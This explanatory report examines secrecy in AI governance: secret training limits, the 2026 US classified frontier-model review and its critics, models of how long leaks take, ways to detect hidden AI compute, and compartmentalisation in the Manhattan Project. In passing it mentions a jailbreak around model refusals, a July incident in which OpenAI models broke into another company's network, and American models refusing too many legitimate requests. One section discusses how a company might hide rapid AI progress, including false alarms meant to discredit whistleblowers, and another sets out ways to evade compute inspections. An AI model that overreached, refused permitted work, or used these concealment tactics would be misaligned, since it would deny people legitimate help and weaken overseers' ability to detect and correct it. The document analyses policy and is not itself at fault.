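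### A limit that companies cannot read

Companies would do most of the work of complying with an AI agreement. The US government could hardly fine a developer for exceeding a training limit that the developer could not have known about. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice of its rule. The government could instead review each planned training run and approve or reject it, if it had the legal power to do so.

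But a company could use the answers to work out the limit. Suppose it knows that the limit is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, so the highest possible figure is 100 times the lowest. If it asks about a run of 10²⁶ operations, the answer reduces that ratio to 10. If it keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, the ratio falls to about 1.2 after five questions in total. The government could refuse hypothetical questions or give vague answers, but then companies could not plan.

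The government could also show the limit to a few people at each company, who would have to make colleagues follow it without explaining why. Whichever method it chose, leaving some groups out could make it harder for companies to comply.

| Who does not know | What could happen at a company that has to obey |
|---|---|
| The legislature | No law obliges the company to comply, or a new law requires something the agreement forbids |
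| The courts | The company cannot appeal against a mistaken order, and the government cannot ask a judge to enforce a correct one |
| Allies | An allied regulator demands test results that the company has orders to keep secret |
| States outside the agreement | The company moves a forbidden run to a country that sees no reason to refuse it |
| Junior officials | One department offers the company money or chips for work that another is trying to stop |
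| The public, including most of the company's staff | Investors take a pause for failure and press the company to speed up, while engineers cannot recognise a breach |

A government could avoid several of these problems by passing a public limit on training and keeping secret only China's promise to follow the same limit. Companies could then read the rule and challenge it in court. They would probably also lobby against it, arguing that their Chinese competitors faced no such limit. The government would know this was wrong but could not say so.

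## The US review of frontier models under unpublished rules

The US review of frontier models is the closest thing so far to a working closed arrangement for AI. It involves one government and mostly companies on its own territory, so it is less useful for judging whether rival states could keep such an agreement than for studying how companies, legislators and outside experts cope with rules they know about but cannot read.

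### What the order allows

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, his administration had resisted AI regulation until models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. A May draft of the order would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

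The White House gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers who submit models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers, among others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Officials also have to maintain the benchmarks, so they could change the threshold later without the public knowing.

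Developers that take part can also help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive a covered model early. The 30-day period ends when those partners receive the model, not when the public does. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 April, and the public would get it some time after 1 May. The order does not require a company to submit a model that only its own staff will use.

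The order bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. But officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and a company cannot sue them for breaking the order, because a clause at the end denies everyone the right to enforce it in court.

### The June action against Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to tell Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to a letter from five senators published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according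 to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit against the government.

The department relied on its authority over exports. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain how the directive could apply to Anthropic's staff. The senators call the authority "infrequently used", while Protect Democracy says the government had never before used it to control access to a model. The department did not disclose its security concern. The senators say it was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's refusals.

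Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private. On 26 June, Mythos 5 became available again to a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The senators say the controls lasted eighteen days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts nineteen, probably because she includes both the first day and the last.

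On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners vetted by the government, at the government's request and without any public order. It released the model on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

The framework did not exist yet, so it cannot have caused either restriction. But a company deciding whether to join a voluntary review will remember what happened to Anthropic. Suppose the review would delay a developer's release by a month, costing it $30 million, but would remove the risk of a sudden suspension that would cost $90 million. If the developer thinks refusing would bring a 10 per cent chance of suspension, its expected loss from refusing is $9 million, so it refuses. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, the expected loss is $45 million, so it submits the model. De Mooy suspects that companies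 have been making this kind of calculation.

By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Government pressure changed how two leading companies released their models, but the public record does not show that the government acted against either for refusing a review. So it is still unclear what a company would risk by declining one.

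### Who saw the framework, and when

The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers expected to be able to read the framework. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that it had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official added that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order does not require publication, and on 4 August Axios reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

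Reports differ on how much the companies already knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported on the morning of a 4 August briefing for companies that those three and Meta had not seen the framework's details. Both reports could be right if the three companies had commented on an early or partial draft but had not yet seen the finished text.

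Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at the briefing, along with several smaller companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google. Forlini also says that the companies reviewed the "current draft", although the White House had called the framework complete. Officials may have finished a version by the deadline and then kept revising it. If so, outsiders do not know which version the companies are following. They also do not know which companies have agreed to follow the framework, since the White House announced no agreements after the meeting.

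The administration had been more open in May, when the Commerce Department named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in announcing testing agreements with them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### What is known of the contents

Some of the framework reached the press on the day of the briefing. Protect Democracy summarises in its filing what people briefed on the meetings told Axios. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define these terms clearly. It leaves out open-source models. During the 30-day review, a model would stay in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and the company's employees would have restricted access.

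If the reports are accurate, the restriction on employees goes further than anything in the published order. A company that relies on its newest model for research could lose much of the use of that model for a month, which would give it a reason to submit the model as late as possible, or to keep it for internal use and never submit it. If outside researchers had the text of the rules, they could point out this problem, and officials could then correct it or explain why it does not arise.

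Leaving out open models is also debatable. Anthropic could switch its models off within hours, but no company can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a check before release matters more for open models. Supporters of the exclusion could answer that an American review would not stop Chinese companies from publishing open models. People who have only seen leaks cannot tell whether the administration had this reason or another.

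### Reasons for keeping it unpublished

The administration has said more about why it wants the review than about why it has not published the rules. A White House spokeswoman described the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Forlini could not establish whether officials were keeping the framework private for national security, to avoid comments from outside experts, or for some other reason.

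A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, partly defends the secrecy. It argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. It also argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, publishing the rules would reveal little to an enemy, which weakens the case for keeping them secret.

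The risk of theft is a stronger reason for keeping the rules unpublished. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models together in government systems could attract attackers. A description of where officials keep a model and how they control access to it might help a thief. That would justify removing those passages from a published version, but not withholding the definition of a covered model or the names of the companies taking part.

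Several critics accept this distinction. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle. She points out that the US government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by secret tests.

Suppose developers plan twelve new models in a year, and a public computing limit catches five of them. The secret tests then show that two of the five are dangerous enough to be covered. The developers of the other three have waited for a test that their models turned out not to need, but the developers of the seven models below the limit knew from the start that they were exempt. Attackers learn the computing limit but nothing about the tests. The main weakness of this approach is that a small, efficient model could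 have strong cyber capabilities and still fall below the limit, because computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### What critics object to

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is awkward for a voluntary rule, which has no legal penalty and depends partly on public pressure. If people do not know which companies have joined, they cannot criticise those that refused. A company that was not at the briefing also has to decide whether to accept rules it has not read.

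On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They included conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and progressive ones such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the organisations accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argue that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench their models and give them too much influence over their own regulation.

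The critics' claims about what secrecy will lead to need to be kept apart from what has already happened.

| Concern | What has happened | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers gain an advantage | Three commented on a draft, and officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions | Customers will come to depend on the largest companies' models |
| The review becomes compulsory in practice | Two companies restricted models under government pressure before the framework existed | Companies that decline the review will suffer for it |
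| Foreign customers lose confidence | Anthropic's users abroad suddenly lost access to two models | Companies and governments abroad will switch to Chinese models |
| Legislators lack information | Senators had to ask the administration what standards it uses | Congress will write worse laws on AI |

The evidence that large developers have an advantage is mixed. Some smaller companies attended the briefing, and so did Nvidia, whose chief executive supports open-source AI. If the framework exempts open models, their developers have less need to know its rules. But they have learned of the exemption only from leaks, so they cannot safely assume that it applies to them or that it will last.

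The senators argue that unpredictable restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models. They say one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline, but they do not name the lab or show that the suspension caused the rise. They also cite a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's network. The victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. The senators suspect that American developers make their models too cautious because they cannot see the government's standards, but developers might do the same under public rules.

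The June suspension is better evidence that sudden government action can harm foreign customers than that an unpublished framework harms them. A published framework might have warned customers that a suspension was possible. But if officials could still have acted within 90 minutes, foreign hospitals and companies would still have needed a backup model.

The effect on allies is harder to judge because their governments have said little. When Axios asked whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments, which a British official planning to test an American model before its release would need to know.

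Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the reviewers are competent. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the benchmarks, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The National Security Agency may be able to fill the gap, but outsiders cannot check whether it can.

Some critics fear favouritism, and a separate dispute supports their concern. A federal judge paused a ban on Anthropic's Claude after finding that the measures appeared designed to punish the company rather than to protect national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A Pentagon official called the ruling a disgrace and said it contained many factual errors. The judge in that case could compare the government's stated reason with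 its actions, but a developer whose model crossed a secret threshold would struggle to show that officials had treated a competitor's model more leniently.

### Congress and the courts

The five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, the day the White House confirmed that the framework was complete. They asked which standards, laws and officials would determine whether the government restricts a model, and how a company could challenge the decision. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a reliable review needs a basis in law. De Mooy describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The executive already reviews such systems, and the bill's drafters may not know what it has learned.

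The order also created a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government find and fix software flaws. The White House announced it in July as GOLD EAGLE, but did not disclose the participating companies or the terms on which they share information. The clearinghouse depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September. Congress had to decide whether to extend them, although there was no public account of who was using them and how.

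On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the review. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts properly classified ones. The government cannot use that exemption for an unclassified framework, though it may be able to withhold trade secrets or records of internal discussions. By 1 September, one of the four, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had addressed the substance of the request, but only to say that it would need more than 20 days. The other three had not addressed it.

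Protect Democracy sued that day and asked the court to order the records released by 30 September. It argued that later disclosure would be little use, because new models were already going through the review and a state legislature was about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones. There seem to be no reports of a ruling. According to Conner, the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

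### The published accord

The White House was more open about the one-page accord that six AI companies signed there on 29 September, which anyone can read. The companies' promises include hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, so a journalist can ask each of them in January for the auditor's name. Nobody can check compliance with the framework in this way without knowing who has joined it and what they agreed to do.

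However, a public promise can demand little. A single page leaves little room to specify which capabilities are too dangerous or how to test for them, and the unpublished framework may be much stricter. The administration could give outsiders some of the accord's benefits without revealing any test if it named the companies in the review and reported how many models it had examined and how many it had delayed.

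Companies may eventually want more of the review to be public too. In November 2026, advocacy groups asked a California court to stop five developers from building and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. The suit does not challenge the framework. But if a developer wanted to argue that the government had examined its model and found no serious danger, it might be unable to say in open court what the examination covered.

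## How long can such a secret last?

Parts of the unpublished American framework reached the press on the day officials briefed companies about it. A secret known to fewer people can last much longer, but how long it lasts also depends on whether it concerns an agreement, a project or a technical method.

A secret agreement may consist of a few pages that a few officials have read. In 1962, fewer than a dozen American officials knew of the promise to remove missiles from Turkey, and they did not acknowledge it as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis until the 1980s. A secret project needs buildings, equipment and staff, which outsiders can notice even if nobody talks. One researcher can memorise a secret method, such as a better way to train a model, and a rival can discover it independently.

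The atomic bomb project involved three secrets, which lasted for different lengths of time. The American public learned of the project in August 1945, after about three years, and could read the Quebec Agreement only in 1954. Soviet intelligence had a description of the bomb's design before the first bomb fell on Japan.

### Counting the people who could talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tries to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He gives everyone who knows it the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes uses this figure as the average number of exposures a year, so the probability that the secret is out after *t* years is

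1 − exp(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

To estimate *p*, he used three scandals: the National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the NSA, with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, this gives about 4 chances in a million per person per year. For the FBI laboratory, with 500 staff and six years, it gives 245 in a million.

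| People who know | Yearly chance of exposure per person | Secret out after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 in a million | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 245 in a million | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 245 in a million | 51% | 97% | 99.9% |

A government that wanted to keep the risk below 5 per cent for ten years could tell 1,257 people at the low rate, but only about 20 at the high rate. An AI agreement with negotiators, inspectors and company executives on both sides would soon involve more than 20 people.

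Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error that affected groups of changing size. The original formula applied the number of people left at the end to the whole period. In one example, in which 5,000 people gradually died, the probability that the secret had been exposed rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies it to a growing group. The correction does not change the figures in the table, which assume a constant number of people. But if 50 people knew about an AI agreement for two years and 5,000 for the next eight, the risk at the low rate would be 15 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if all 5,000 had known from the start.

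The formula still has a flaw. It uses a yearly probability as a rate, so the expected number of exposures can never exceed one a year, however many people know the secret. The standard formula for independent leaks gives nearly the same results for most of the table, but for 5,000 people at the high rate it gives a first-year risk of 71 per cent rather than 51.

The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out. Nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden, so the three cases may make exposure look more likely than it is. Grimes also counted entire workforces, although far fewer people knew the secrets. If only 1,000 NSA employees knew about the programme, the same calculation gives a rate 30 times as high. Grimes acknowledges both problems, which push the estimate in opposite directions.

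Hagen also points out that a leak may not expose anything. Several people had described the NSA's surveillance before Snowden, including an AT&T technician in 2006, but with little effect. Snowden brought documents. An official who revealed a secret AI agreement without producing its text might be just as easy to ignore, especially if both governments denied it.

### The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat

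A spy who tells only one foreign government does not expose a secret in Grimes's sense, because the public still does not know it. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, asked about the project's plants but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. The following year, officials told a few leaders of Congress about the bomb to get its funding approved. Most other members learned of it when the public did.

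Soviet intelligence had at least two good sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had been passing on secrets since 1941, and in June 1945 he handed over a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, offered his services in late 1944, when he was 19. Neither knew about the other, so the Soviet side could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

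American investigators did not identify Fuchs as a Soviet spy until 1949. For four years, the government had kept the atomic bomb's design from its own citizens and allies without knowing that its main rival already had it. A government that hides an AI project could likewise continue to accept the drawbacks of secrecy long after it had lost most of the benefit.

Efforts to keep a project secret can also reveal it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that those countries were probably working on a bomb. A rival might draw a similar conclusion if a group of AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing on one subject.

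The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden from rivals for much longer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing and producing these weapons but provides for no regular inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while building up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes secretly worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. Much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make biological weapons, so photographs of the buildings were weak evidence of a weapons programme.

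In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Insiders provided the decisive evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Britain and the United States first raised Pasechnik's account with Soviet leaders in private. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992.

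Alibek later said that Biopreparat had employed about 30,000 people, the same number that Grimes used for the NSA. Yet about 15 years passed before Pasechnik defected, while the NSA programme was exposed after six. Soviet staff had no free press to approach and could not easily leave the country. For similar reasons, China might be able to hide a violation of an AI agreement for longer than the United States could, so American officials have a reason not to rely on leaks to reveal a Chinese violation.

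### Signs of an undeclared AI project

An undeclared AI project needs chips, which only a few companies make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

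The AI Futures Project expects that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they worked together, according to *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the project's researchers disagreed about covert projects, so the precision of the 98.5 per cent figure is misleading.

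Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to combine many small sites into one training run.

A large site is hard to hide because its chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts look for the cooling equipment in satellite images and compare it with building permits. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. The table shows how the outward signs shrink with the number of chips. Its last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed and uses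 the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Chips | Power | What outsiders could see | Time needed to break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that looks too large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 4 weeks |
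| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Over 9 months |

MIRI's limit would therefore be very hard to enforce against someone who already had hidden chips. A project that wanted to overtake the leading companies would need far more chips and would be much easier to find. As training methods improve, though, a site too small to worry about today could matter in a few years.

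Electricity records help to find data centres in the same size range. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and a site of that size could also be mistaken for one of millions of ordinary business customers.

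This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also stress that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares possible hiding places for AI chips. A government could in principle run 100,000 chips under the sea, but satellites would probably detect the construction and perhaps the maintenance ships. A mine would make repairs easier. An ordinary industrial building would be simpler still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

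A project could also hide in a publicly known data centre. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI admits that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. Satellites are little help in finding such a project, so inspectors would have to check the declared work instead.

The people involved can also reveal a secret project. A government might notice that several well-known researchers have left their jobs without announcing new ones, or that specialists in chip cooling keep travelling to a town with no known data centre. It could also wait for a defector to disclose the project. Baker and colleagues cannot say how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

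Unlike satellite images, a network intrusion could reveal what the project has achieved. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, attackers could steal or monitor models in today's leading data centres, and probably in the most advanced ones under construction. But a government that discovered a violation this way might keep quiet to protect its access.

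More kinds of evidence help most when they can fail separately. Suppose construction, electricity use, deliveries, staff movements and hacking each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a project in a given year. If the five are independent, the chance that none exposes it is 17 per cent. But convincingly disguising the project as a factory might explain the construction, electricity use and deliveries. If those three always succeed or fail together, the chance that the project goes unexposed doubles to 34 per cent.

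### How long a method stays exclusive

The time competitors take to catch up gives a rough idea of how long an advantage in training methods lasts. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open, meaning that anyone could download them, while the best American models were closed, so the figure is also a rough guide to the lag of open models. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that open models from all countries lagged by only about three months.

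These estimates compare public models, so they leave out the time a model spends inside the company before release. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model equals its test scores seven months after the release. If the open model's developer finished it two months before publishing it, the first company had the ability to itself for 11 months.

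A lag of seven months doesn't show that a secret leaked after seven months. The competitor may have found the same method independently, worked it out from published research, or trained its model on the outputs of the leader's model. It may also have used a different method or more chips. An open model can also match a closed one on a benchmark and still be worse at tasks the benchmark leaves out.

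A rival can take years to catch up even after a secret leaks, so a long lag does not show that the secret held. The Soviet Union had the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but needed four more years to find enough uranium, build reactors and test a weapon. A rival AI developer could steal a training method and lack the chips to use it. An arbitrary detail that two teams were unlikely to choose separately, such as the same unusual setting in their training code, would be better evidence of a leak than the length of the lag.

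The lag might also be longer if the company never released the model, because competitors could not study its answers and might not know that the ability was possible. But secrecy would do little to slow competitors who were already working on the same idea.

### Could a company hide very rapid progress?

Contributors to an online forum have debated whether a company could hide an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most of the research and quickly surpass people in every important field. The essay that started the debate describes this as somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

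Its main argument is that AI workers would keep secrets better than human ones. A company could monitor everything they wrote, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving, which few human researchers would tolerate. A small team might direct thousands of AI workers while the company moved junior staff to other projects, to avoid a wave of departures that could reveal the secret. In Grimes's model, at the high rate, 5,000 people have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret within six months, compared with 0.6 per cent for 50 people.

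Such a company would need money, customers and data centres, which critics can cite as obstacles to keeping the secret. The essay's middling guess at the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, and it notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025. A company could keep selling its weaker models, or give a few financial firms limited access to stronger ones. The data centres would be visible, but most would exist before the rapid progress began, and they look the same from outside whether their chips serve customers or do research. An analyst might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but to be sure, she would need to know how much computing each answer took.

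One reader doubted that progress would come in a sudden jump, arguing that more intelligent systems may not be proportionately more useful and that cheap, slightly worse models can do much of the same work. The essay's author replied that progress could be smooth inside the company but look sudden from outside if research sped up while new models were released no more often than before.

The reader's argument is stronger where several companies have made similar progress, while the essay's is stronger if one company has already pulled ahead, since that company needs to hide only how fast it is moving, perhaps for just a few months. Foreign spies might still find out, but this would not help the public unless the spies' government disclosed what they found.

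An employee could warn the public, but people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI and might not believe the warning. Another reader suggested that a company could make this worse by spreading false alarms about its own progress, so that nobody would believe a real one. During the discussion, the essay's author became somewhat more hopeful that an employee could make a credible claim, for example with records of a model doing research on its own or a large collection of internal messages. Dividing staff into separate teams would make it harder for any one employee to collect that evidence.

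## Where compartmentalisation fails inside a project

Separating teams makes it harder for an employee to collect evidence for the public and for a spy to collect secrets for a rival. Suppose an AI project depends on ten secrets, and each of ten teams knows a different one. If a rival tries to recruit one person from each team, with an even chance of success each time, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of learning all ten. If everyone knew all ten, the rival would need only one success in ten attempts, which it would almost certainly get. But some flaws can be found only when people from two teams compare what they know, and compartments also keep those people apart.

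The Manhattan Project left the fullest record of both effects. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the US Army applied the need-to-know rule to almost every part of the project. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Managers split up the plans of the production plants and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so outsiders could not easily guess the purpose.

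These rules probably limited what some informers could take. Soviet agents recruited staff at the project's Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors, but Chicago and Los Alamos had agreed not to exchange information about weapons. Fuchs and Hall, who passed on the bomb's secrets, worked at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk across teams. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could have argued that the worst leaks came from the place with the weakest compartments, but Fuchs would have learned much of the design from his own work even under stricter rules.

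### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Even the senior staff knew only that they were separating uranium, not how a bomb would work. In 1944, Los Alamos sent the physicist Richard Feynman, then 26, to deal with the consequences, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*.

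Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff at Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when measuring the uranium-235 content of their samples, even though Los Alamos had sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and see what they were doing. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. He asked whether it would explode, which nobody there had considered. The Army complained that his visit had upset the staff.

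The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and believed that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much at once. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and makes them far more effective. By Feynman's rough estimate, a chain reaction in water needs only a hundredth as much uranium. Such a reaction would not destroy a city, but the radiation could kill people nearby. Scientists at Los Alamos understood the physics but did not know how the plant stored its uranium. The plant's staff did not know the physics, and the officers who dealt with both sites did not know enough of it to notice the danger.

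Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be stored together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. The fairly simple solution was to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the liquids and keep the boxes of uranium further apart. An Army colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining them. Feynman replied that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how neutrons worked. Using a line from Oppenheimer, he added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plants.

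Feynman told this story decades later to entertain an audience, and he probably exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up if nobody had acted. But he had a good reason for refusing to give rules alone. The plant was still changing, and an engineer who knew only a rule about boxes would not know what to do with a new tank. Similarly, if an AI company told engineers which tools a model may use but not what the model did in earlier tests, they would have no way to judge whether a new tool was safe.

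Instructions without an explanation can be enough when an instrument detects the danger. A laundry worker quoted by The Nuclear Secrecy Blog spent her days at Oak Ridge holding clean uniforms up to a device and sending back any that made it click. She was checking for radiation, but learned this only after the United States had used the bomb. She could do the job without knowing its purpose, but she might not have worried if the device had broken and stopped clicking.

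### Lost time

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the US government to study atomic weapons, thought that compartmentalisation had delayed their development. The chemist Harold Urey was under orders not to discuss with Szilard or Enrico Fermi whether large amounts of uranium-235 could be produced. As a result, Szilard writes in his reminiscences, they "failed to put two and two together". No physicist in the United States could tell the government that a uranium bomb was practical until British scientists, who worked under looser rules, pointed it out. Szilard later told Congress that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier.

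That figure is doubtful, and Groves was not to blame for this delay, because the orders to Urey came from the civilian programme that preceded Groves. Szilard also describes other obstacles. Between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. Later in 1940, work stopped for six months after officials dissolved an advisory committee, partly because some members were not American citizens. Szilard opposed keeping information from his colleagues, but he did want to keep it from Germany. In 1940 he suggested withholding one of Fermi's key measurements from publication, and Fermi lost his temper.

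Others complained about the rules under Groves. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be exempt from them. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the policy to working "with three hands tied behind your back", as the National Counterintelligence Center records. British scientists found the project too divided to work efficiently and noticed that the Americans also used the policy as an excuse for telling them less.

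Groves defended compartments as good for efficiency as well as security, because they kept people at their own tasks. The Nuclear Museum gives the rule for most staff as "Stick to your knitting!" *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) adds that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many components the project needed. His argument is reasonable for people building a factory to a finished design. He also told staff to telephone him directly if they thought anything would delay the bomb by even a day, but a worker who did not know what the project was making would often not recognise a delay.

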